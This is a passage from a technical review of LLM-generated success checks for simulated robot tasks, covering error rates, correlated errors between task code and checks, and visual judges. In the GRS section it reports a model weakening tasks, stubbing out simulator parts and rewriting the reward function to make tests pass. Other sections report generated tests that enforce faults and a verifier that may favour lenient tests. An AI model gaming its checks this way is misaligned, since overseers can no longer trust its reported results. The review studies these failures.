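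SEES also trains on steps outside the 18 tasks, such as putting a drumstick in a bowl, and the agreement test doesn't cover the checks for these steps. Some indirect evidence suggests that these checks were useful. After three rounds of practice, GR00T N1.5's success rate rose from 47.2% to 55.7% on the short tasks and from 9.5% to 13.1% on the longer activities used to choose the practice steps. These rates come from the official checks, so the robot had not merely learned to satisfy the generated ones.

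No other study seems to have run generated and human-written robot checks on the same rollouts. Invented tasks usually have no official check to compare against, so researchers often ask a language model whether the generated check matches the instruction. For *RoboLab* (2026), OpenAI's o1 generated 812 tasks across 59 scenes. The researchers extracted the instruction and success conditions from each task and asked o1 whether they matched. Because the same model generated and judged the tasks, it could misinterpret an instruction the same way both times and miss the error.

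In *RoboPlayground* (2026), each generated task includes code for a goal state, and the success check must return true when run on that state. People also judge whether the scene matches the task description and whether the goal state is physically plausible. Together, these tests give good evidence that a check accepts at least one finished state. However, the stated conditions for a successful task don't require the check to return false for any state, so a check that always returned true would meet them.

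### Error rates that count different things

Several studies from earlier sections also report figures that resemble error rates, but the figures count different things:

| Source | Author of the checks | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | GPT-3 | Success functions that were wrong | 8.9% |
| RoboGen | GPT-4 | Tasks with a fault in the reward or the division into subtasks | 6 of 155 (4%) |
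| GenSim | GPT-4 | Tasks that a human reviewer turned down for any reason | 20% to 59% |
| OMNI-EPIC | A language model | Human judgments that differed from the check's verdict | 27.3% |
| Gong and colleagues | Four model and prompt combinations | Tasks whose generated code did not run | 4% to 36% |
| *SEES* | GPT-5.6 Sol | Rollouts on which the two checks disagreed | 37 of 900 (4.1%) |
| *SEES* | GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks with at least one such disagreement | 5 of 18 (28%) |
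| Song and colleagues | Mostly people | Tasks with at least one confirmed fault in the check | 49 of 142 (35%) |

The figures of about 4% for RoboGen and SEES aren't directly comparable, because RoboGen's is a share of tasks and SEES's is a share of rollouts. Counted by task, SEES's figure is 28%. This doesn't show that its checks are worse than RoboGen's, because RoboGen's team looked for mistakes by inspection, while the SEES researchers counted every task in which at least one rollout produced a disagreement.

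The table also does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol writes better checks than people do. Song and colleagues built states that they expected the checks to misjudge, whereas the SEES comparison used only states that one policy reached. A search like Song and colleagues' would probably find more faults in SEES's checks.

OMNI-EPIC's figure is the closest to a measurement for fully invented tasks, because the model wrote both the world and the check. The figure is much higher than SEES's rate per rollout, but OMNI-EPIC used an earlier generation of models, so the invented tasks may not explain the whole gap.

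### Failures caused by unstated criteria

In *OpenRUA*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 controlled simulated robots by writing code, without access to the success checks. The researchers examined 413 failed episodes from three existing benchmarks and assigned one main cause to each. In 79 episodes, the check required something the instruction did not state, and in another 19 the check contradicted the instruction. Together, these mismatches account for 24% of the failures.

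| Benchmark | Failures examined | Criterion not stated | Check contradicts instruction | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | 104 | 42 | 17 | 57% |
| RoboCasa365 | 302 | 36 | 2 | 13% |
| CaP-Bench | 7 | 1 | 0 | 14% |
| All | 413 | 79 | 19 | 24% |

LIBERO-PRO and RoboCasa365 had almost the same rate of mismatches per episode. On LIBERO-PRO, 59 of 800 episodes were affected, or 7.4%. On RoboCasa365, 38 of about 500 were affected, or about 7.6%. The RoboCasa365 total is an estimate based on its 302 failures and 39.4% success rate. Mismatches make up a larger share of failures on LIBERO-PRO mostly because Claude Opus 5 succeeded much more often there, which left fewer failures from other causes.

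The 24% comes from established benchmarks, so it is not an error rate for generated checks, nor is it a rate of false rejections, because an unstated criterion can be reasonable. In 14 episodes, Claude Opus 5 pulled a drawer out by 62 to 136 mm and stopped, but the check required more than 140 mm. Many people would accept 136 mm as open, and some would not accept 62 mm. The analysis covered only failures, so it could not find false acceptances.

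An audit of *Embodied Playground* (2026), a benchmark of long robot tasks, found that rules or thresholds that were not fully disclosed affected 574 of its 645 scored failures, or 89%. This is much higher than the percentage in *OpenRUA*, but the two are not comparable. The 89% includes every failure that a missing rule or threshold affected, even if the robot also made a mistake, whereas *OpenRUA* assigns each failure only one main cause.

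### Solvable problems that do not match the description

Symbolic planning offers a cleaner test of whether a language model has defined the right task. A planning problem lists objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the facts that must be true at the end, which are the goal. A separate program, the planner, searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal. In a robot task, the starting facts correspond to μ₀ and the goal to g.

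Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, asked language models to turn written descriptions into such problems. The tasks involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Some descriptions listed every fact, while others summarised the goal, such as turning each stack of blocks upside down.

Zuo and colleagues judged whether an answer was correct by comparing it with a reference problem. Their program turns both problems into graphs of objects and facts, then adds any facts that the goal implies but doesn't mention. The answer is correct if renaming its objects can make the two graphs identical. This method accepts different ways of writing the same problem, which a text comparison would reject.

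Of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, 94.4% were solvable but only 24.8% were correct. Checking whether a planner can find a valid plan would therefore miss most of the wrong problems. GenSim's filters have the same weakness.

The 24.8% probably understates how often GPT-4o identified the right goal. The models often added object types that were not in the supplied definitions, probably because their training data included other versions of these planning domains. An answer with these extra types can still describe the goal correctly.

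Newer models have mostly closed this gap. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, repeated the test on about 60 problems from *Planetarium*, without showing the models any examples. On the first attempt, 93.2% of GPT-5.5's problems were correct, compared with 96.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 18.3% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

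The remaining errors are hard to detect. GPT-5.5 could revise its problems after feedback from a planner and from a language model that compared each problem with its description. All 59 problems that finished this process were solvable and had the reviewing model's approval, but four still differed in meaning from the reference.

Rosa and colleagues also compared the reviewing model's verdicts with their own on 24 outputs from their main experiments, which used GPT-4.1 mini. The verdicts agreed in only 13 cases. The model rejected eight faithful problems and accepted three unfaithful ones. The sample is small and the model is weak by current standards, but the result is a reason to be cautious about evaluations like RoboLab's, where only a language model judges whether a check matches its instruction.

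Planning problems are also easier to define than most robot tasks. A block is either on another block or not, and the model doesn't have to decide how many centimetres off centre it may be. Rosa and colleagues also tested problems with numbers and durations, but they had no way to check whether these had the same meaning as the reference. They could only check for an exact structural match, which GPT-5.5 achieved for 7% of these problems. The other 93% are not necessarily wrong, because a problem can represent the task faithfully without matching the reference exactly.

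### How the policy's success rate changes the result

If a robot rarely succeeds, most of the rollouts that even a reliable check accepts can be failures. A check that falsely accepts 2% of failed rollouts and falsely rejects 4% of successful ones would be wrong on about 3% of rollouts at GR00T N1.5's success rate of 47.2%. That is slightly less than the 4.1% of rollouts on which the checks disagreed in *SEES*.

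If a weak policy truly succeeds in 5% of 1,000 rollouts, the check accepts 48 of the 50 successes and 19 of the 950 failures. About 28% of the 67 accepted rollouts are therefore failures. If the policy succeeds half the time, the check accepts 480 successes and 10 failures, so about 2% of the accepted rollouts are failures.

In general, if *p* is the true success rate, *a* the false acceptance rate and *b* the false rejection rate, the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong is

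*a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *b*)*p*].

The table applies this formula to the same check at five success rates. The last column gives the corresponding share for rejected rollouts.

| True success rate | Success rate according to the check | Wrong among accepted | Wrong among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 67% | Less than 0.1% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 8% | 1% |
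| 50% | 49.0% | 2% | 4% |
| 90% | 86.6% | 0.2% | 27% |

For a weak policy, the false acceptance rate matters far more than the false rejection rate. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, raising the false rejection rate from 4% to 9% would increase the share of acceptances that are wrong only from 28% to 29%. Reducing that share to 5% would require lowering the false acceptance rate from 2% to about 0.27%. Showing with 95% confidence that a check's false acceptance rate is this low would take about 1,100 independent failed rollouts with no false acceptances.

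The calculation uses average rates, but errors tend to concentrate in a few tasks, as in *SEES*. A false acceptance rate of 2% over 100 equally common tasks could mean that two checks accept every failure and the other 98 accept none. Reviewing a few accepted rollouts from every task would find those two checks quickly, but a small random sample from the whole collection could miss them.

The false acceptance rate also depends on how the policy fails. When Song and colleagues judged RoboTwin rollouts again with repaired checks, they reversed 10.2% of the successes of π0.5 (official success rate 46.2%) but only 3.3% of those of LingBot-VA (93.1%), which fits the pattern in the table. But LingBot-VA had few real failures, and by these figures the original checks had accepted about 31% of them, compared with about 8% for π0.5. This is probably because a strong policy's failures are more often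 near misses, which are harder for a check to detect.

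## Whether errors in the check go together with errors in the task

People wrote the task code in SEES, so a faulty generated check would usually conflict with a correct task. When one model writes both the task and its check, it can make the same error in both, so that they match. Many systems would then keep the faulty task, because they accept any task whose demonstration passes the check.

### Four combinations of right and wrong

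Task code is wrong if its starting state or goal does not match the instruction, and a check is wrong if it misjudges states that rollouts reach. Every generated task therefore belongs in one of four cells, whose shares A, B, C and D add up to 1:

| | Check right | Check wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task code right | A | B |
| Task code wrong | C | D |

The correlation coefficient for this table, φ (phi), is

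φ = (AD − BC) / √((A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)).

The correlation between errors in the check and errors in the task code is 0 if checks are wrong equally often whether or not the task code is wrong, and 1 if checks are wrong in exactly the tasks whose code is wrong.

The coefficient is informative only if the model writes the goal and the check separately. GenSim uses a single goal list for both, but OMNI-EPIC and AnyTask have a separate success function, which could be right even when the rest of the code is wrong.

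### Three sources of dependence

A model that misreads the instruction can make the same error in the task and the check. Suppose the instruction is to put a mug to the left of a plate, and the camera faces the robot, so the robot's left is on the right of the image. If the instruction means the robot's left but the model takes it to mean the left of the image, the model will set a target on the wrong side of the plate and will probably write a check for the same side.

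A model can also interpret the instruction correctly but get a fact about the scene wrong, as GPT-4 did when it misinterpreted a joint angle of zero for RoboGen's folding chair. It could make the same kind of mistake about the direction of an axis, or about whether an object's recorded position is its centre or its base. Better documentation of the simulator can correct such mistakes, but it would not resolve an ambiguity in the instruction, such as whose left it means.

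The third source is filtering, which creates a correlation even if the model's errors were uncorrelated. If a system discards every task in which the task code and the check disagree, only cells A and D remain, and φ among the remaining tasks is 1. Someone who audited only the published tasks would find every wrong task paired with a wrong check. To measure the correlation before filtering, researchers need the discarded tasks as well.

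### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose that 10% of task codes and 10% of checks are wrong. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of tasks. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

| Task code | Check | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | An ideal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 81% | 85.5% | Keeps the task |
| Right | Wrong | 9% | 4.5% | Discards it |
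| Wrong | Right | 9% | 4.5% | Discards it |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1% | 5.5% | Keeps the task |

The ideal filter in the last column removes every task that disagrees with its check, but keeps those where both are wrong. If the errors are independent, it keeps 82% of the tasks, and about 1.2% of those (1/82) are wrong. At a correlation of 0.5, it keeps 91%, and about 6% of those (5.5/91) are wrong. The system with correlated errors therefore passes more tasks, but a larger share of them are wrong. At a correlation of 1, the filter removes nothing, so 10% of the tasks it keeps are wrong.

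This calculation ignores the fact that a task with errors in both its code and its check passes the filter only if the two errors match. If the code opens the wrong drawer and the check sets an impossible threshold for the right one, the demonstration fails and the filter discards the task. Errors usually match when they have a common cause and seldom do when they are independent.

Suppose that one in ten of the coincidental double errors match, and that all of those with a common cause do. With independent errors, about 0.12% of the kept tasks are wrong (0.1 out of 81.1). With a correlation of 0.5, a common cause accounts for 4.5 of the 5.5 percentage points of double errors, and about 5.1% of the kept tasks are wrong (4.6 out of 90.1). The share of wrong tasks is therefore about forty times as high with correlated errors as with independent ones, up from about five times.

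Real filters also miss some disagreements. A check that is too lenient will pass a correct demonstration, so the filter keeps the task and its faulty check. Such a check will often pass a wrong demonstration too, even when the two mistakes are unrelated. If many checks are too lenient, more wrong tasks will get through the filter than these figures suggest.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

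No study seems to have measured whether errors in the check go together with errors in the task for generated robot tasks, although several authors have argued that they do. Li and colleagues note that the same model often writes both the program and its check. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which is about software written by AI agents, explains how a program can pass its tests when both are based on the same misinterpretation. It leaves open whether a second agent with a separate context is enough to prevent this, or whether that agent must also use a different model.

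The classic evidence comes from a test of a proposal to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking a majority vote. The calculated benefit assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

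Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, but on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software engineering, calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs.

φ can be low even when two versions share nearly all of one version's failures. One version from the University of California failed on 97 inputs. A version from the University of Virginia failed on 94 of those 97, but on only 0.23% of all inputs (2,297 failures). φ for this pair is just 0.20, because it can't exceed 0.21 when the failure rates are this unequal. A study of generated tasks should therefore publish all four cells of the table, not only the coefficient.

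Some of the shared faults were ordinary gaps in reasoning. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student checked for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think that a defect in the specification caused any of the common faults they found. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and one explanation they suggest is that compilers and tests catch the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If so, compilers and tests have the same effect as the filter in the calculation above.

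The students never discussed the work, whereas one model often writes both a task and its check in the same conversation. This suggests that a generated task and its check share more errors than the students' programs did. But the students all wrote the same program, while task code and a check do different jobs. For example, a bug that places a bowl inside a wall can't also occur in a check of where the bowl ends up.

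### Models that make the same mistakes

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

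The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Many programs had to find the smallest circle containing three points but instead found the circle through all three, which can be far larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. Using a different agent did not remove such mistakes. Ron and colleagues could calculate φ for 158 pairs of programs from different agents, and in 87 of them it was exactly 1, meaning both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. For pairs from the same agent, φ was exactly 1 in 34 of 52.

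Even so, combining programs reduced failures from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Programs with correlated errors can therefore still be worth combining, and the same should apply to adding a second check.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues studied which kinds of variety best reduce shared failures, using 12 models, 224 programming problems, five languages and three prompt styles. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of solutions to a problem failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed, the figure was 71.8%.

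A majority vote of three solutions achieved 43% of the reliability gain expected if the solutions had failed independently, but only 27% when all three came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for unconventional solutions. If robot checks behave the same way, rewording the prompt to get a second check from the same model would be a weak safeguard, and asking a different model would be somewhat better.

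These studies count failures on the same input, but two programs can fail on one input in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the errors match. It compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

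More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models should therefore make fewer mistakes in both the task code and the check, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes may match. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate of matching on legal questions, where models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

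The percentages themselves don't apply to robot tasks. A multiple-choice question offers a few wrong answers, and its author may have chosen them to be tempting. A model writing code can go wrong in far more ways, so two unrelated mistakes would match less often.

### Tests that repeat the bug

Unit tests are a closer comparison because, like success checks, they are code that evaluates the result of other code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written for standard programming problems. They kept one program per problem and excluded programs with obvious faults. Each model then wrote tests, either in a conversation that already contained the faulty program or in a new one with only the problem description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct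 one.

Tests that a model wrote after seeing the faulty program detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. Once a model had the code, adding the description improved detection by only about 2 percentage points. Prompting the model to reason step by step or to verify its own tests did not eliminate the difference.

Tests written from the description were often less likely than the others to reach the faulty behaviour, but more likely to state the correct result. Since the difference did not come from running less of the program, Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that it came from the quality of the expected results. In a robot pipeline, this would be a reason to have the model write the check without access to the task code. However, tests written in a new conversation still missed three quarters of the faults, and these figures can't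 show how many of those tests repeated the bug and how many never reached it.

An experiment on three large scientific and data-processing libraries shows the effect of a filter. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) inserted faults into 145 past changes to the libraries and had a model write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it.

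Existing test generators keep a test only if it passes on the code the model was given. In this experiment, that rule would have discarded every test that revealed a fault and kept every test that required the faulty behavior. A robot pipeline that rewrites a check until the demonstration passes has the same bias. But the researchers inserted these faults themselves, so the experiment measures how often a model copies a mistake from existing code, not how often it makes the same mistake in both the code and the test when it writes both.

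Tests written without access to the code come closer to measuring that. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran the suites on a correct program written by a person and on wrong programs that the models had written for the same request.

| Model | Suites that failed the correct program | Suites that failed wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
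| Claude Fable 5 | 44% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 65% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 | 70% | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58% | 84% |

Claude Fable 5's test suites failed the correct program 44% of the time and wrong programs 13% of the time. This would happen if the model's tests and its wrong programs contained the same misreading of the specification. But the evidence is weak, because the 13% comes from only seven code repositories, with a 95% interval from 1% to 29%, and the 44% covers a larger set. GLM-5.2's suites failed wrong programs more often than the correct one.

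The table also shows that separately written tests often contain errors that do not correspond to any error in the task. Koziolek, Ashiwal and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Control Logic Test Case Generation using Large Language Models*, found the same with programs for industrial controllers. They gave GPT-4 the code of ten small programs, such as one that calculates a flow rate and one that generates a sine wave, and asked for test inputs with the expected outputs. In many cases the expected outputs were wrong.

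These mistakes were easy to notice because GPT-4 had not written the programs. When it miscalculated an output, the program returned a different value and the test failed. This is cell B of the two-by-two table, where the task code is right and the check is wrong. Wrong assertions in generated tests can therefore be evidence that the errors do not match, and on their own they are not evidence of shared errors.

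### Writing the check first, or revising both

The evidence so far suggests that the model writing the check should not have access to the task code. One argument for having the same model write both is that writing a check requires it to commit to an interpretation of the instruction. If the task code reflects a different interpretation, running the two together exposes the contradiction.

In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 455 functions from existing software projects. A model first wrote tests for a missing function, then the function itself, and could revise both whenever a test failed. With GPT-5-mini, 78% of the functions passed the projects' own tests, which the model never saw. Writing the function directly gave 68%, and writing tests first but never revising the tests gave about 70%.

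In less than 10% of the failures, the model damaged correct code to satisfy a wrong test or dropped a valid test that wrong code had failed. In most of the remaining failures, the function passed all the model's tests but failed the project's. Yu and colleagues attribute these to an incomplete understanding of the task. Joint revision had removed many contradictions between the function and its tests, but it could not remove errors that they shared.

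The robot system in *GRS* (Zook, Sun and colleagues, 2024) works in a similar way. It turns a photograph of objects on a table into a simulated task, using GenSim's framework and scripted demonstrator. A model writes the task code, then uses that code and the task description to write tests of whether a demonstrator can do the task. If a test fails, a model given another prompt decides whether to repair the task code or the tests, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

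The tests needed repair about once in every two tasks, so the tests and the task code contradicted each other fairly often. The demonstrator's average reward rose from 0.49 without repairs to 0.65 when the system could repair only the task code, and to 0.71 when it could also repair the tests.

These rewards are calculated from the generated goals, so they do not show that the goals matched the descriptions better. Some repairs made tasks easier by removing objects or enlarging target areas. In a few cases, the model replaced parts of the simulator with stand-ins or rewrote the reward function. The model was prompted to find the easiest fix that would reduce the number of failing tests, which favours agreement over correctness.

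One of the printed tests is also very weak, because it passes once the demonstrator issues one pick-and-place command, even if no object moves. Zook and colleagues did not compare the results with human-written checks, so it is unknown how many of the repaired tasks followed their descriptions.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could measure the correlation directly by comparing pairs of task code and checks written by the same model with pairs written by different models. They could take 200 instructions and four models from different companies. Each model would write task code for every instruction and, in a separate conversation, a check. Pairing each model's task code with each model's check gives 16 pairs per instruction, including four in which the same model wrote both. Each model would also write a second check in the same conversation as its task code.

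All the tasks and checks would need to use the same object names and the same functions for reading the simulator state, so that any check could run on any task. People would write a reference check for each instruction and a set of test states that includes several ways of finishing the task and several near misses. The reference check would show whether each task starts unfinished and has a goal that fulfils the instruction. The test states would show whether each generated check gives the right verdicts.

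Comparing three kinds of pair would then separate the causes of shared errors:

| Authors of the task code and the check | What can make their errors coincide |
|---|---|
| Different models | Difficult or unclear instructions, and mistakes that many models make |
| One model, separate conversations | The same causes, plus the model's own habits |
| One model, one conversation | The same causes, plus copying from its earlier code |

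If 10% of task codes and 10% of checks were wrong, each pair of authors would produce about two double errors, where both are wrong, in 200 instructions if the errors were independent, and 11 if their correlation were 0.5. That difference is large enough to detect, but smaller differences between kinds of pair would need more instructions. The researchers should count all four combinations of right and wrong task code and check before any filtering, then run the filter to see how many of the double errors match.

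An experiment could give half of the models that write checks documentation stating which end of each joint is open. This would show how many shared errors come from wrong assumptions about the scene. The task instructions should be new, so that no model has been trained on a published check for them.

The result would determine the remedy. If shared errors were common only when one model wrote both the task and the check, having a different company's model write the check would remove most of them at little cost. If they were nearly as common with two different models, adding a second model would help little, and people would have to clarify the instructions or review the tasks themselves.

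## Testing a generated check against a second source

Until someone runs that experiment, people who build these systems have to choose a second source without knowing how many mistakes it shares with the first. They can still compare the information available to each source. For example, a model that reads a check may not be able to tell which end of a joint's range means the door is open, but anyone who watches the video can see whether the door is open.

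| Second opinion | What it sees | Main cost | Mistakes it could share with the first author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model reading the code | The instruction, the task code and the check | A model call per task, before any simulation | A misread instruction or a misread joint value |
| A vision-language judge | The instruction and images of a rollout | A model call per rollout | A misread instruction, but not a misread joint value |
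| An agent that writes the check before the solution exists | The instruction and a description of the scene | An extra agent session per task | A misread instruction or scene, but nothing copied from the solution |
| A person | Video, and the code if necessary | Seconds to minutes per task | Few, mostly where the instruction is ambiguous |

### A verifier trained on generated success tests

Code review takes little compute because it needs no simulation. In GenSim, the model reviews its own task this way through critic votes. In *Real-Time Verification of Embodied Reasoning for Generative Skill Acquisition* (2025), Yue, Guo and colleagues trained a separate verifier for tasks like RoboGen's. A language model proposes several solutions to each task, each with a scene, a list of subtasks, a reward function or motion-planning code for each subtask, and success tests. The verifier reads the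 solutions and predicts which will work, so the system doesn't spend time training a robot on the others.

To get training data for their verifier, Yue and colleagues ran 150 solutions to 30 tasks, and 83 of the solutions succeeded. They counted a subtask as a good example only if its own success test and the test for the whole task both passed. They compared the trained verifier with five general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, that reviewed the same code.

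| Solutions kept | Success rate on new tasks | Success rate on tasks seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 67% | 56% |
| Those a general-purpose model approved | 74% to 78% | 60% to 65% |
| Those the trained verifier approved | 91% | 92% |

The last row uses the best of five ways to combine the subtask scores. The other four gave 80% to 89% on new tasks, still better than any general-purpose model.

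A language model wrote the success tests, so the 91% is the share of approved solutions that passed the model's own tests. The verifier also takes these tests as input, so it could learn to prefer solutions with lenient tests, which are easier to pass.

One solution to "Knock On Door" doesn't include a knock. Its subtasks are to move to the door, grasp it, move it slightly "for the knock", move it back and release it. If the generated tests passed this solution, the verifier was trained to approve it.

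### Agentic Skill Discovery

*Agentic Skill Discovery* (Zhao, Weber and Wermter, 2024) uses one model to write the checks and another to examine the results. GPT-3.5 proposes tasks for a simulated arm at a table with two cubes, a plate and a drawer. For each task it writes three success functions, and three reward functions for each success function. The robot trains on the rewards, and GPT-3.5 revises the best reward functions over three rounds without changing the success functions. GPT-4V then examines key frames from videos of policies that passed, and only the policies it accepts enter the robot's skill library.

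Zhao and colleagues also inspected the policies themselves and published the counts for 21 tasks. In total, 220 policies passed their generated checks, but 103 of them (47%) had not done the task. GPT-4V rejected 94 of these 103 and 15 of the 117 valid policies. Of the 111 policies that both the generated checks and GPT-4V accepted, nine (8%) had not done the task.

That average combines two very different groups of tasks. In one, the robot has to move an object, for example by picking up a cube or opening the drawer. In the other, it only moves its arm or gripper, for example to reach a cube.

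| Tasks | Passed the generated check | Valid among those | Also accepted by GPT-4V | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 that involve moving an object | 116 | 21 (18%) | 28 | 7 (25%) |
| 8 that involve only the arm or gripper | 104 | 96 (92%) | 83 | 2 (2%) |
| All 21 | 220 | 117 (53%) | 111 | 9 (8%) |

In the harder group, GPT-4V caught 88 of the 95 failures and rejected no valid policy. The 7 failures it missed still made up a quarter of the policies it accepted, because the generated checks had passed so few valid ones. The counts also depend heavily on a few tasks. Pushing two cubes close together accounts for 31 of the 94 correct rejections overall.

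Another task was to close the drawer with a cube inside, much like the bowl task in Section 1. The policies for this task scored very well on the generated success functions, but neither GPT-4V nor the researchers found any that had completed it.

The second judge did not catch a task that was already complete at the start. GPT-3.5 also proposed "close the drawer", although the drawer starts shut, and three policies for this task passed both judges. A shut drawer looks the same whether or not the robot closed it. Zhao and colleagues marked the task as inappropriate and left it out of their human counts.

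The researchers also didn't show GPT-4V any policy that had failed its generated check. Many more policies failed than passed, and the researchers considered wrong rejections rarer and less harmful than wrong acceptances. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often the generated checks rejected policies that had completed the task.

### How often visual judges are wrong

Other visual judges have done much worse than GPT-4V did here. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use one in *RoboTwin 2.0* to find out why a generated robot program fails. They tested it on 130 recorded attempts, giving it the instruction, a series of images and the program.

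| Actual result | Judged a success | Judged a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 29 successes | 16 | 13 |
| 101 failures | 61 | 40 |

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.302. The accompanying text describes the observer as too quick to report errors, but the published counts match the 29 successes and 101 failures only if a "positive" is a success. In that case, the observer marked 61 of the 101 failures as successes.

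The observer's verdicts were almost useless for telling successes from failures. Successes made up 22% of all attempts and 21% of those the observer accepted. It was right 43% of the time, whereas a program that always answered "failure" would have been right 78% of the time. It mistakenly accepted stacks of misaligned boxes and overlooked shoes that pointed the wrong way. When it recognised a failure, it found the faulty step in 12 of 40 cases.

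The observer used an early-2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a broader and more recent comparison, tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.50. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole, no model scored above 0.60.

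All five models trained specifically to detect failures scored below the general-purpose models they were built from. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, labelled nearly every attempt a failure. Its developers had reported 80.6% accuracy, but about 80% of the attempts in their test were failures, so a model could score about that well by labelling every attempt a failure.

Navasardyan and colleagues also informally read some of the reasoning behind wrong answers from Gemma-4-31B, an open model that came a close second. The model tended to assume success when the images were ambiguous. In one case, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model described it as clearly visible in the bowl. They did not measure how often this happened, but a bias of this kind would make such judges poor at catching false acceptances.

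Cropping the images to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 2.3 points. The crop corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash also scored 0.77 on the two simulated sources, but the answers it was graded against there come from the simulators' own success checks, including those of some LIBERO tasks. Section 5 describes faults in such checks, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be correct verdicts.

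A judge can also give a score instead of a yes or no. In *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*, a vision-language judge receives the task description and eight images from a rollout, then rates how completely the robot did the task. The final rating is an average over several runs. In one case, a robot put a stick on top of a bin instead of inside it, and the rating was 2.40 out of 10. A check that tested only whether the stick was above the bin would have passed this attempt.

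The same judge scored a correctly opened laptop 7.96 and a rope task 6.00, although it identified the rope task as solved. A pass mark of 7 would therefore reject the rope task. As with RoboGen's rewards, someone has to decide which score counts as success.

The evaluators compared the models' ratings with human ratings on ten published tasks from RoboGen and GenSim. GPT-4V's completion ratings followed the human ones, but those of two smaller open models, Cambrian-8B and LLaVA 1.6, did not. The evaluators scored agreement by dividing the correlation between the two sets of ratings by the average difference between them. This score is hard to interpret because a correlation of 0.8 with an average difference of 2 points gives the same result, 0.4, as a correlation of 0.4 with a difference of 1 point. The score also can't be converted into a rate of wrong verdicts.

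### Writing the check before the demonstrator

The systems described so far test a check after a model has written it. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is instead designed to prevent the check and the solution from influencing each other. Given a request and one short recording of a real robot in the target scene, AI agents rebuild the scene in simulation. One agent lists the task's stages, the conditions for completing each stage, and forbidden shortcuts, such as making an object jump to its goal. Another turns this list into a success check, which nobody may change once work on the scripted demonstrator begins.

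A third agent then writes the demonstrator. It can run its program from a set of practice starting states and see whether each run passes the check, but it can't read the check. The system accepts the demonstrator only if it passes from starting states that the agent couldn't use for practice.

This is stricter than AnyTask, where the model reads the check while it writes the demonstrator. The new starting states can expose a program that works only in the practice scenes, but not a check that is wrong everywhere, because a check that wrongly accepts an open drawer in the practice scenes will also accept one in the final test. The check and the demonstrator also follow the same list from the first agent, so they can share its mistakes, as in SciHorizon-eLab.

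Once the demonstrator has passed, a video model turns each simulated recording into realistic video, and another agent compares each video with the simulator state and with real images. This works well for finding objects that the video model added, but it mostly tests whether the video matches the simulation, rather than whether the simulation follows the instruction.

Automatic tests check the video before this review, and Zhang and colleagues verify that those tests work. They deliberately damage a good recording, for example by deleting an object or shifting an event in time, and require each change to be caught by the test meant to detect it. The same method would work for a success check.

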